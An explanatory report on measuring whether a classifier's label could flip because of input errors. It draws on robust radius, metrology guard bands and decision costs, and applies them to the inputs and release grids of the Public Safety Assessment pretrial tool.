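Researchers who study deliberate attacks on classifiers use a different measure, the *robust radius*, which is the size of the smallest change to the inputs that alters the label. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) define the size of a change as the largest amount by which it moves any one input. If the radius is 0.01, the label cannot change while every input is less than 0.01 from its recorded value. If a laboratory knows that its errors are always smaller than the radius, the flip probability is zero and the laboratory doesn't need to run a simulation.

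The robust radius can be very misleading when errors can exceed it, because it describes the worst possible error, not a likely one. For example, an image might have 10,000 pixels and a linear score that gives every pixel a weight of the same size. The most damaging change shifts each pixel slightly in whichever direction moves the score towards the cutoff, so the 10,000 small effects add up. Random camera noise raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of its effect cancels. If the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation equal to the robust radius, the margin ratio is √10,000, or 100. An attacker could change the label by altering each pixel by no more than the typical noise, but the noise would practically never change it.

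The radius also doesn't reflect which inputs are in doubt. In the invented tree, a person with four convictions and no missed dates who turned 25 today is low risk but was high risk yesterday, so their radius is one day of age. If a clerk has checked the birth certificate, the age isn't wrong, and none of the errors in the invented audit would change the label either. The flip probability is then zero, even though the radius is tiny.

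An object far from the boundary can also have a fragile classification. In a small simulation, Shy and colleagues gave one such object a large measurement error, and about 22% of its simulated readings fell on the other side.

Another difficulty is that the radius depends on the units of the inputs. In the linear pretrial tool, the 24-year-old's label changes if convictions, missed dates and age in years all move by about 0.27 in the right directions. If the developers record age in decades, this radius falls to about 0.17, although nothing about the person has changed. One solution is to divide each input by its standard uncertainty. For a linear score with independent errors, the straight-line distance to the boundary in those units exactly equals the margin ratio.

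For a large neural network, computing the exact radius is impractical. Yan and Weng instead pick one promising direction and search along it for the point where the label changes. A smaller change in another direction might also change the label, so their estimate can be too large and doesn't guarantee that all smaller changes leave the label the same.

### Is a case near the boundary more likely to be wrong?

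Most published tests of boundary distance examine whether it reveals *misclassifications*, cases where the label differs from the truth. Whether an input error could change the label is a different question, since a model can misclassify a case whose inputs were recorded perfectly. But if misclassifications cluster near the boundary, a short distance is at least a useful warning.

Yan and Weng found such a cluster in image classifiers. In one network, the median radius was 0.00089 for correctly classified images and 0.00017 for misclassified ones. They then compared the radius with the usual measure of confidence, the probability that the network gives to its chosen category. They scored each measure by how often it gave a higher value to a randomly chosen correctly classified image than to a randomly chosen misclassified one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For this comparison, they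 used networks that they had trained to push mistakes towards the boundary. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the best-performing network scored 0.96 with the radius and 0.94 with the probability. On ImageNet, which is larger and harder, the radius scored 0.85 and the probability 0.87. Yan and Weng write that their method beats the other confidence scores on every data set, but on ImageNet that could only be true of their training method, not of the radius.

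A given radius can also mean different things in different networks. When Yan and Weng trained a network on deliberately altered images, the median radius rose roughly fourfold for correctly classified images and threefold for misclassified ones, but this made the two no easier to tell apart. A cutoff of 0.0004 would have caught more than half of the mistakes before this training and fewer than half afterwards. In another network, the same training improved detection from 0.93 to 0.95. Anyone using a radius cutoff would have to set it separately for each network.

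The linear formula is harder to apply to DNA sequences because letters can't change gradually, so the classifier's output has no slope. Karr, Bowen and Porter (2022), in *Structure of Classifier Boundaries*, simulated 5,869 "reads", fragments of 101 letters from three viruses, and used a simple classifier to assign each read to a virus. It was right 82% of the time. They then changed one letter at a time to each of four alternatives (the other three letters or "unknown"), which gave every read 404 neighbours. For 30.5% of the reads, at least one neighbour received a different label from the read itself. The rate was 65% among misclassified reads and 23% among correctly classified ones.

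Of the reads with a disagreeing neighbour, 39% were wrong, compared with 9% of the others. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but most of the reads it flags are correct, and it misses 382 of the 1,081 mistakes. Karr and colleagues also calculated the neighbour measure described earlier and found that it separated right from wrong labels about as well as the classifier's own probabilities. Checking every neighbour would increase the computing time from an hour to 17 days, but a random sample of 20 neighbours was enough to estimate the measure with an error of about 5%.

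Counting neighbours still doesn't give a flip probability, because some errors are much more common than others. Suppose a sequencing machine misreads one letter in a thousand and every substitution is equally likely. A read with four disagreeing neighbours out of 404 is next to the boundary, but its flip probability is only about 0.1%, because about 90% of reads contain no error and most single errors don't change the classification.

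### Learned scores against distance

There is also evidence that another signal can identify mistakes better than distance. Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, worked with support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between categories. They trained the classifier on part of the data and used another part to train a second model to learn where the classifier tends to be wrong. They then set aside the 10% of cases that looked most uncertain and measured the error rate on the rest. The second model's score gave a lower error rate than distance on all ten data sets.

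The comparison is not an entirely fair test of distance. With more than two categories, the boundary lies where the two highest scores are equal, but Franc and Prusa used the highest score alone. On the three data sets with only two categories, their measure was proportional to distance, and the learned score still did better, reducing error rates from 2.0%, 3.7% and 3.0% to 1.3%, 0.4% and 1.7%. Part of the gain probably came from the second model being more flexible. The classifiers could draw only straight boundaries, while most of the best learned scores used neural networks, which could pick out groups of mistakes far from the boundary.

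Yan and Weng's later results point the other way. They tested a learned score called RelU, which did worse than the network's ordinary probability on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and worse than the radius on CIFAR-10. However, they trained RelU on about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a network that is 97.5% accurate gets only about 25 of those wrong. Franc and Prusa's second model had over 1,000 mistakes to learn from on one of the two-category data sets. A learned score is probably worth trying if developers have a large set of known mistakes to train it on. Otherwise, distance is the safer choice.

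### Free text and other inputs with no error scale

All the methods that estimate a flip probability require an estimate of how large the input errors are likely to be. A pretrial officer's written notes have no standard deviation, and there may be no single correct version to compare them with. Testers can only alter the notes, for example by rewording a sentence or reordering the facts, and see whether the label changes. If three out of twenty rewordings change it, the model is sensitive to wording. But the 15% is not a flip probability, because nobody knows how often officers would have used those words, and a tester who chose different rewordings might get 0% or 50%.

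A model's own uncertainty does not always rise when an alteration makes it less accurate. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, using twelve models and eight ways of estimating uncertainty. Adding the option "None of the options is correct", which left the right answer unchanged, lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Replacing the right answer with that option lowered accuracy by 12 to 33 points. Average uncertainty rarely rose to match, so the models were often just as confident in their new mistakes. The best model answered only 47% of the original questions correctly, and stronger models may behave differently.

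Uncertainty on the original question was more informative. When the extra option was added, the best method for the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, distinguished answers that would become wrong from those that would stay right by giving the former higher uncertainty in about 80% of comparisons. When the option replaced the right answer, this fell to 65%, and for some other models the signal was no better than chance. Fazla and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is not yet reliable enough to predict whether an individual answer will change.

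Some errors in text can be measured. If a court uses software to transcribe interviews, staff can compare a sample of transcripts with the recordings and count how often the software gets a name wrong or drops the word "not". They can then simulate those errors in the same way as errors in conviction counts.

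## How large must the margin be before a result is reported as firm?

Someone has to choose how high a flip probability can be before staff stop treating the category as firm. Testing laboratories make this choice whenever a customer asks whether a product meets a limit. JCGM set out the methods in a 2012 guide to *conformity assessment*, which means determining whether an item meets a stated requirement.

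### Limits on the true value and on the reading

A *tolerance limit* is a bound on the true value, such as the pressure of 490 kPa that a drinks container must withstand. It corresponds to a classifier's cutoff. An *acceptance limit*, which can differ from the tolerance limit, is a bound on the measured value. The laboratory passes or fails an item by comparing the reading with the acceptance limit.

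The *conformance probability* is the probability that the true value meets the requirement, given the measurement. In one of JCGM's examples, a container bursts at a measured 509.7 kPa, with a standard uncertainty of 8.6 kPa. The margin ratio is 2.3 and the conformance probability is 99%, so the flip probability is 1%.

If a requirement has both a lower and an upper limit, whether a result is firm depends on its distance from both, not just the nearer one. JCGM describes a motor oil whose viscosity must lie between 12.5 and 16.3 mm²/s. A sample measures 13.6, with a standard uncertainty of 1.8. Its true viscosity has a 27% chance of being below the lower limit and a 7% chance of being above the upper one, so the probability that it conforms is 66%. The same applies to a "moderate risk" category, which lies between low and high risk.

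### Taking the reading at face value

The simplest rule is *simple acceptance*, in which the acceptance limit equals the tolerance limit. A pretrial risk tool works this way if it labels everyone at or above the cutoff "high risk". The rule is also called "shared risk", because the producer and the customer agree to share the consequences of mistakes. When a reading falls exactly on the limit, the chance of a mistake is 50%.

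Laboratories that use simple acceptance usually limit how uncertain the measurement may be. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a guide from UKAS, the British body that accredits laboratories, includes a rule that passes a vehicle if it weighs less than 2,200 kg on a scale whose 95% uncertainty is at most ±100 kg. UKAS calls a decision "worthless" if nobody considers the measurement uncertainty at any stage.

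A cap on uncertainty reduces the number of doubtful cases but does not resolve those that remain. With the largest uncertainty this rule allows, a vehicle weighed at 2,190 kg passes even though there is a 42% chance it is overweight.

### Guard bands

A guard band is the gap between the tolerance limit and an acceptance limit set some distance from it. If the container's maker wants to be surer that every accepted batch is strong enough, it can require a reading well above 490 kPa. The width of the band determines the highest possible chance that an accepted item breaks the requirement. For normal errors, a limit on one side only and no prior knowledge of the item, the figures are:

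| Guard band, in standard uncertainties | Chance of a wrong acceptance at the acceptance limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.84 | 20% |
| 1.28 | 10% |
| 1.64 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 2.33 | 1% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% |

The further a result is inside the limit, the less likely its classification is to be wrong, but statistics alone can't determine how large the margin should be. When JCGM wrote its guide, the international standard for inspecting machined parts had a default guard band of 2 standard uncertainties. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, lists the 2017 edition of the same standard with a band 83% as wide and a maximum risk of 5%.

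The table also assumes that the laboratory knows its standard uncertainty. Often it has only an estimate, and an estimate from a small sample requires a wider margin. JCGM gives the example of nandrolone, a steroid that occurs naturally in some animals but that farmers may not use to promote growth. The legal threshold is 2.00 µg/L. A laboratory that estimated its standard uncertainty as 0.20 µg/L from ten samples sets its margin by multiplying that estimate by 1.83 instead of 1.64, so it treats readings of 2.37 µg/L or more as suspect. An audit of ten court files would need at least as large an adjustment, but an audit of 200 would need almost none.

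In the nandrolone test, the guard band lies beyond the limit and protects the farmer from a false accusation. JCGM calls this *guarded rejection*, and calls the container maker's stricter rule *guarded acceptance*. Guarded rejection also suits speeding tickets. Suppose the speed limit is 100 km/h, the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the reading, and police want to be 99.9% sure a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. They should ignore readings below about 107 km/h. A driver measured at 104 km/h would not get a ticket, even though the probability that they were speeding is 97%.

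Guard bands on both sides of a cutoff create a zone where neither category is firm. ILAC describes a rule with four results: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The conditional results still show which side of the cutoff the reading was on, whereas a classifier that abstains reports no category.

UKAS gives an example in which the laboratory retests items in the doubtful zone. But if the laboratory stops at the first pass, an item with a 50% chance of passing each test has an 88% chance of passing within three tries. Averaging all the readings avoids this problem, although an error common to every reading would remain.

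### Two kinds of mistake

A guard band that reduces *false acceptance* (passing an item that breaks the requirement) increases *false rejection* (failing an item that meets it), and vice versa. In JCGM's example, a factory's machine produces 10 bad resistors in every 100, and the factory inspects them with a meter, using guard bands of half a standard uncertainty. Of the 100 resistors, 84 pass, including one bad one, and 16 fail, including seven good ones. With no guard band, the same formulas give about two bad resistors accepted and four good ones rejected. The guard bands therefore lead the factory to reject about one more bad resistor and about three more good ones.

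The trade-off is worse in JCGM's example of ball bearings, where 4.2% exceed the limit and the maker wants no more than 0.1% of its output to be bad bearings that pass inspection. This requires a guard band of 1.3 standard uncertainties, which makes the chance of a false rejection 7.5%. Under JCGM's formula, this means that 75 of every 1,000 bearings made are good but fail inspection, although JCGM interprets it as 75 of every 1,000 that fail. About 41 bad bearings per 1,000 made also fail, so nearly two thirds of the failures are good bearings.

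These figures are averages over everything the factory makes. ILAC calls this average *global risk*, and it calls the chance of a mistake about one particular item *specific risk*. ILAC warns that a rule with a global risk of 2% can pass an item whose specific risk is close to 50%. A manufacturer can reasonably care only about the average, because its resistors are interchangeable. But an arrested person near a cutoff can face a high risk of being mislabeled even if most other people's labels are right, so a court should look at specific risk as well.

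### Why the population matters

The guard-band table ignores how common different true values are, which can make a fragile classification look fairly safe. Suppose true values in a population follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The measurement has a standard uncertainty of 0.5, the cutoff is 1.0, and one person's reading is 1.2. The margin ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which gives a 34% chance that the true value is below the cutoff.

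But only 16% of the population have true values above 1.0, and there are more people a little below the cutoff than a little above it. A reading of 1.2 is therefore more likely to come from someone whose error was upward than from someone whose error was downward. JCGM's formula allows for this by taking a weighted average of the population mean and the reading:

best estimate = (m/σ² + r/u²) / (1/σ² + 1/u²)

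standard uncertainty of the estimate = 1/√(1/σ² + 1/u²)

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the population, r is the reading and u is the standard uncertainty of the measurement. The weights are 1/1² = 1 for the population and 1/0.5² = 4 for the reading, so the best estimate is (0 + 4 × 1.2)/5 = 0.96, with a standard uncertainty of 1/√5 = 0.45. This estimate is below the cutoff, and the true value has a 54% chance of being below it too, so the label is more likely to be wrong than right.

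| Reading | Category | Chance of a wrong category, ignoring the population | Chance of a wrong category, using the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Below cutoff | 34% | 21% |
| 1.20 | Above cutoff | 34% | 54% |
| 1.82 | Above cutoff | 5% | 15% |
| 2.17 | Above cutoff | 1% | 5% |

A guard band of 1.64 standard uncertainties puts the acceptance limit at 1.82, where the risk of misclassification is 15% rather than the intended 5%. Reducing the risk to 5% would require a limit of 2.17. Readings below the cutoff are safer than they appear, because the correction moves them further from it.

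The correction matters much less when the measurement is precise. If the standard uncertainty were 0.1 instead of 0.5, a reading of 1.04 would have the same margin ratio of 0.4, but accounting for the population would raise the chance of a wrong label only from 34% to 38%. This is one reason laboratories can often ignore the population. They may also know nothing about it, as when a customer sends in a single instrument with no history, and then they have little choice but to rely on the reading.

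A court would have to decide which population to use. Suppose the person with a reading of 1.2 belongs to a group with a mean of 1 instead of 0 and the same standard deviation. The best estimate becomes 1.16, and the chance that the true value is below the cutoff falls from 54% to 36%. Two people with identical records could then get different results because staff had assigned them to different groups. That may be acceptable if the groups are counties with different record systems, but many people would object if they were neighbourhoods or races, even if the statistics were accurate.

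Staff also risk making the correction twice. A model fitted to noisy inputs already gives those inputs smaller weights, as explained in the discussion of training on imperfect records. Staff should therefore correct the estimated inputs, such as the likely true number of convictions, and rerun the model on them, without also pulling its final score towards the population average.

### When a check is worth its cost

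The right guard band depends on the cost of a wrong category and on what else staff could do. Suppose a wrong category costs W, abstaining costs A, and a right category costs nothing. If the flip probability is p, then reporting the category costs p × W on average, and abstaining always costs A. Abstaining is therefore better when

p > A/W

C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters, developed this kind of rule in the 1950s and analysed it further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). His machine would leave a character unidentified if its best guess was too likely to be wrong. With two categories, abstaining is never worthwhile if it is more than half as bad as a mistake, because the more likely category is wrong at most half the time.

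Checking the record is often better than abstaining, since it produces an answer. If a check costs K and removes all the error in the inputs, it is worth making when the flip probability p is greater than K/W, where W is the cost of a wrong category. The 24-year-old with three recorded convictions has a flip probability of 29%. If a wrong category costs 100 and a full check costs 5, reporting the label unchecked costs 29 on average, so the check saves 24.

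The break-even point is a flip probability of 5/100, or 5%, which corresponds to a guard band of 1.64 standard uncertainties. A band of 2 is right if a mistake costs about 44 times as much as a check, and a band of 2.33 if it costs 100 times as much. People who choose a band without discussing costs are still assuming such a ratio.

A check that removes only part of the error can also be worthwhile. If the clerk spends 5 on verifying the convictions and leaves the missed court date unchecked, the average chance of a wrong category afterwards is about 16%. The expected cost is 5 + 16 = 21, still less than 29. By the same test, the clerk should then check the missed date if doing so costs 5 and the remaining flip probability is above 5%.

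The two mistakes may cause very different losses. Suppose a false "high risk" label causes a loss of 100 because it can put someone in jail, a false "low risk" label causes a loss of 25, and a full check still causes a loss of 5. Staff should then report "high risk" without a check only if the flip probability is below 5%, but they can report "low risk" without one if it is below 20%. The guard bands therefore extend 1.64 standard uncertainties above the cutoff and 0.84 below it.

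In the invented pretrial tool, the cutoff is 0 and the standard uncertainty of the score is 0.36, so scores above 0.59 are firmly high and scores below −0.30 are firmly low. The 24-year-old's score of 0.20 lies between these limits, so the label needs a check. With five recorded convictions, the score would be 0.80 and the label would be firmly high.

If no check were possible and staff had to choose a category, by these figures reporting "low risk" for the 24-year-old would do less harm on average. There is a 71% chance that "high risk" is the right category, but the average harm from reporting it would be 0.29 × 100 = 29, compared with 0.71 × 25 = 18 for "low risk". Choosing "low risk" on this basis amounts to moving the cutoff, which is justified only if the people who set the cutoff did not already take the same harms into account. If they chose a high cutoff because they thought jailing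 someone unnecessarily was worse than a missed hearing, adding a guard band for that reason would count the harm twice. The guard band should reflect only the additional harm of applying the rule to a false record.

Mistakes near a cutoff can matter when the consequences change abruptly there, even though a person with a 49% risk is hardly different from one with a 51% risk. In Kentucky, one extra point could remove a recommendation for release without money bail, and the difference between jail and release is as large for people near the cutoff as for anyone else. Such mistakes matter less when the consequences change gradually. For example, motor oil that is slightly too thin probably works almost as well as oil that just meets the limit.

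Guard bands can also create more work than staff can handle. In the population above, guard bands of 1.64 standard uncertainties on both sides of the cutoff would cover readings from 0.18 to 1.82, which is 39% of the people measured. If the standard uncertainty were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the bands would cover only 8%. When so many cases are doubtful, improving the records for everyone may take less work than checking the doubtful cases one at a time.

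### Who chooses the costs?

JCGM treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision and leaves it outside the guide. According to ILAC, the customer specifies the decision rule and bears the risk of a wrong result, unless the law prescribes a rule that the laboratory must follow. The parties should agree on the rule before the measurements, because the same reading can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wider one, and a laboratory that set the band afterwards could choose the outcome. The laboratory then has to state the rule in its report.

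This arrangement is harder to apply to a pretrial tool. The court is the customer, but an arrested person who gets a false "high risk" label may spend the night in jail, and nobody asked that person to share the risk. The mistake does the court little harm, so a court that considers only its own interests may choose too narrow a band. It would be better for a legislature or a public rule-making body to decide openly how to weigh the harm of a mistake against the effort of checking, and to hear from both defendants and victims. The comparison doesn't have to be exact. If people can agree that a wrongful night in jail is at least 20 times as bad as an hour of a clerk's time, they have a reason to check any "high risk" label with a flip probability above 5%.

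Public bodies sometimes set the band themselves. In sports doping tests, the World Anti-Doping Agency adds a guard band of 1.645 times the largest standard uncertainty it accepts from a laboratory. ILAC notes that this band is the same for every laboratory, however precise its own measurements are. An athlete's result therefore doesn't depend on differences in guard bands between laboratories. A court system could similarly set one band for all its counties, based on the worst records it is willing to accept.

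### From laboratories to machine learning

Abstaining has been part of machine learning since Chow, and is usually called the "reject option". But a classifier that abstains when its predicted probability is close to 50% would treat Anna and Ben alike, although only Ben's record contains a doubtful entry. The rule has to use the flip probability to detect fragile classifications.

Bilson and colleagues connect the laboratory approach to machine learning by treating conformity assessment as a simple kind of classification. They argue that JCGM's 2012 guide cannot fully cover trained classifiers because it assumes a fixed rule and threshold, whereas training adds its own uncertainty. They recommend reporting the probability of every category, which someone would need to apply a reject rule. But they don't propose a guard band or say how high a probability must be before a user can act on it.

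Their two case studies also show how hard it can be to include input errors. In the first, they classified land cover from satellite images. Atmospheric haze makes the brightness of the ground uncertain, so they generated 25 plausible versions of the measurements for each of 189,142 pixels. The classifier was wrong for 1.2% of test pixels from the year of its training data and 5.7% of those from the following year, so a reporting rule based on the first year's error rate would have needed revision.

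In the second case study, a neural network classified pulse signals from wearable sensors to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It was wrong about 21% of the time on patients who were not in its training data. Bilson and colleagues did not explicitly model errors in the input signals because they considered the available methods too slow for such a large task. The network's probabilities could still help reject likely misdiagnoses, but they could not separately show how often a cleaner signal would have changed the label.

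The clinician example described earlier, from the European guide to pulse signals by Harris and colleagues, includes a fourth result near the treatment limit, reported as a full probability distribution instead of a single value or an interval. A clinician who treats the patient only when a 95% interval lies wholly above the limit in effect uses a guard band of about 2 standard uncertainties. For a normal distribution, the chance of treating unnecessarily is at most 2.5%, because only one tail lies below the limit. A full distribution is more useful than the interval because the clinician can calculate this chance for the individual patient and compare it with the cost of the drug and the harm of delay.

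A fixed guard band in score units is hard to use with trained models whose scores change abruptly or unevenly as the inputs change. A maximum flip probability serves the same purpose and works for any model that staff can simulate. The invented decision tree gave the 24-year-old a "low risk" label with a flip probability of 30%. That label has no useful margin to compare with a guard band, but it fails a 5% limit and even a 20% one. A pretrial tool with a handful of inputs is much easier to simulate than a neural network that reads pulse signals, provided that someone has measured how often the records are wrong.

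## How accurate are the inputs to pretrial risk tools, and when does an error change the result?

To calculate a flip probability, you need to know how often each input is wrong and what the tool would do with the correct one. For the PSA, anyone can work out the latter by hand, because Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) publishes how the tool works. Error rates for the inputs are much harder to find.

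### From nine facts to a release level

The PSA adds up separate totals for missing court, any new arrest and a new violent arrest. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for each answer. A dash means the fact doesn't count towards that total.

| Fact | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
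| Current charge is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
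| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |

Software converts the first two totals into scaled scores from 1 to 6:

| Scaled score | Missed-court points | New-arrest points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | 5 or 6 | 7 or 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 to 13 |

Anyone with at least 4 of the 7 possible violent-arrest points gets the violence flag. The PSA has eleven cutoffs, five on each of its two scales and one for the flag.

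The local table that matches these scores to release conditions has the missed-court score on one side, the new-arrest score on the other and a release level in each box. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the table applies only after a judge has decided to release someone, so it doesn't include detention. Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) has three levels. People at Level 1 get court reminders and a few basic conditions. Level 2 adds a check-in at least once a month. Level 3 requires check-ins at least twice a month, and the court can also demand money bail unless the offence is minor.

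### Which inputs are likely to be wrong

Age is nearly exact, but some people have given police different dates of birth at different arrests. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) describes a person who is 21 according to the jail and 31 according to the state's criminal history. Under the manual's guidance, staff should use 31 if that person has ten years of adult arrests.

Seven of the nine factors depend on staff finding a person's earlier cases and reading them correctly. In most places, staff look these up in local databases, according to APPR's *Pretrial Readiness*. The scoring rules are also intricate. A prior sentence counts only if a judge imposed at least 14 days on a single charge. A 20-day sentence counts even if the person left jail after 10 days. Two 10-day sentences don't count, and neither does a two-year sentence that the judge suspended. Someone who adds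 up days in jail instead of reading the sentences can easily get this wrong.

In July 2017, San Francisco staff apparently miscalculated how many days a 19-year-old arrested for gun possession had previously spent in jail, which made his PSA score wrong. A judge followed the PSA-based recommendation and released him. Five days later Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer, was shot dead, and prosecutors charged the 19-year-old and another person, who both pleaded not guilty. KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017) reports that the head of the organisation that scored the PSA gave this account of the error and promised to retrain staff on how jail sentences appear in criminal records. The article doesn't give the correct score, so it is unclear whether the recommendation would have changed. The judge also had access to the 19-year-old's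 criminal record and charges.

The scoring manual has rules for unclear records, and most of them favour the defendant. If staff can't tell whether an out-of-state charge is still pending, they leave it out. If they can't tell whether a conviction was violent, they don't count it as violent, and they usually treat a conviction of unknown severity as a misdemeanour. These rules create a systematic error because they can lower the scores of people with unclear records but rarely raise them.

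A missed court date counts even if there is no proof that the person received the summons, and even if the person says they were in hospital. Staff can pass the explanation on to the judge, but they can't change how the date is counted. Missing one hearing scheduled for two cases counts as two missed dates, which adds 4 missed-court points instead of 2. These scores follow the rules, so even a perfect audit would leave them in place, although a judge might reasonably think they overstate the risk.

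The last input, whether the current charge is violent, depends on which charge the police choose. Staff check the charge at booking, when police hand the person over to the jail, against a local list of violent offences. If prosecutors later change the charge, staff should update the score. The list can also be wrong. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* warns that a county can significantly compromise its results by failing to keep its list up to date. An error in the list would affect everyone charged with the misclassified offence.

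### One person, one change at a time

For example, a 23-year-old might have a pending charge, one prior misdemeanour conviction and no missed court dates. Neither the current charge nor the conviction is violent, and the conviction didn't lead to a sentence of 14 days or more. The pending charge and the conviction add up to 2 missed-court points and 4 new-arrest points, so both scaled scores are 3. The person also has 2 violent-arrest points and no flag.

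The table shows what happens if one fact in this record is wrong. It uses Montana's grid and those of Tuolumne County, California (2024), the City of New Orleans (*New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, undated), and the Superior Court of Calaveras County, California (*Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*). A higher level means stricter conditions, but the levels aren't equivalent between places.

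| What is really true | Missed-court score | New-arrest score | Montana | Calaveras | Tuolumne | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record is correct | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The person is 22 | 3 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| No charge was pending | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | **1** | **1** |
| There was no misdemeanour conviction | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The conviction was for a felony instead | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
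| There is also a felony conviction | 3 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| The misdemeanour was violent | 3 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| The person missed court last year | 4 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 2 | **4** |
| The person missed court three years ago | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| The conviction led to 14 days or more in jail | 3 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| The current charge is violent | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **3** |

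Eight of the ten changes alter at least one scaled score. The violent charge leaves both scores at 3 but raises the violent-arrest total to 4, which triggers the flag. The flag adds a level in New Orleans. In Montana it leaves the level unchanged but allows the judge to depart from the grid and require money bail. Only a felony mistaken for a misdemeanour makes no difference, because each adds one point.

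The effect on the recommendation depends heavily on the local grid. The level would change in eight of the ten cases in New Orleans, five in Montana, one in Tuolumne and none in Calaveras. Which record to check also depends on the place. In Montana this person is already at the lowest level, so a false entry can't have made the recommendation stricter, and the only dangerous errors are omissions or a wrong age. In Tuolumne the clerk should check whether the charge is really pending, because a case that closed months ago might still look pending if nobody entered the outcome.

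An error that doesn't change the release level could still influence a judge who sees the scores. Montana's grid shows the share of released people at each score who had no warrant for missing court. That share is 84% for a score of 3 and 70% for a score of 4. One missed court date from three years ago would move this person from 84% to 70% but leave the release level at 1.

Changing one input at a time also understates the effect of some record errors, because one missing conviction can affect several inputs. Suppose the search missed an out-of-state robbery conviction that led to two years in prison. The correct record would add one point for a felony, one for a violent conviction and two for the sentence. The new-arrest total would rise from 4 to 8 and the scaled score from 3 to 5. The release level would go up in all four places, including Calaveras.

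### Why "any single error" flags everyone

A rule that treats a PSA score as fragile whenever one wrong input could change it would flag everybody. The middle bands of the new-arrest scale are two points wide, so every total in them is at either the bottom or the top of its band. A person with 3 points drops to a lower score if any one of the facts behind those points is false, and a person with 4 points moves up if the record omits any fact that counts. Only people with 12 or 13 of the 13 possible points would keep the same scaled score despite any single wrong input. On the missed-court scale, a single wrong input could change the scaled score at every possible total, from 0 to 7.

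Errors in some inputs are more likely to change the score than errors in others. The two points for a prior sentence raise the scaled new-arrest score by exactly one step for anyone who has 8 points or fewer from other facts. The San Francisco mistake therefore involved one of the worst inputs to get wrong. A mistake about a misdemeanour adds or removes only one new-arrest point, which changes the scaled score for only some people.

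Applying the rule to the release level would flag fewer people. In Montana, no single wrong input can change the grid level of a person aged 23 or over with an empty record. But the rule would still flag the 23-year-old in the example and many others near the edges of the grid.

A better rule would account for how likely each error is, which requires error rates. In the Montana example, if age is certain and the recorded entries are right, four kinds of omission could change the level: a felony conviction, the violent nature of the misdemeanour, a recent missed court date and a jail sentence. If these omissions were independent and each had a 1% chance, the flip probability would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. At 5% each, it would be about 19%. Under the earlier assumptions, a check is worthwhile above 5%, so the clerk could skip it in the first case but not in the second.

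### What is known about the error rates

APPR's scoring manual and its guide to high-fidelity implementation give no error rate for any of the nine factors. Without such rates, a court can list the errors that would change a person's result, as in the table above, but it can't say how likely each error is.

APPR has done the most to prevent arithmetic errors. *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate scores by hand and requires counties that build their own software to run it on 200 test cases before using it. APPR recognises that this leaves the harder problem unsolved. Its implementation guide says automation "will not ensure that court or criminal history data are interpreted correctly". Automation can also introduce errors if software that copies data from a court database fills in the wrong answer.

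To find misread records, APPR recommends that a reviewer rescore a sample of cases and calculate an accuracy rate for each factor, and that an outside expert audit randomly selected cases. Counties that follow this advice should have the figures needed for the calculation, and could publish them. Not every county has such a process. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, January 2025) still recommended that the county introduce continuous quality improvement. There is also little published research on how often two pretrial officers would score the same case the same way.

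In APPR's method, the reviewer looks up the same database entries as the first scorer, so the resulting accuracy rates would overstate how often the inputs are true. They would still show how often staff misread the database.

APPR's *PSA Research* summarises validation studies from several counties, which compare PSA scores with what people did after release. Scores based on false records make the predictions somewhat worse, but the studies don't show how many scores are wrong. They do show that records can be incomplete. In Kane and McLean counties in Illinois, researchers had no statewide criminal records and so couldn't count all new arrests. A court that scored people from equally limited records would miss earlier convictions elsewhere, which is why the manual tells staff not to complete a PSA when the state or national database is down.

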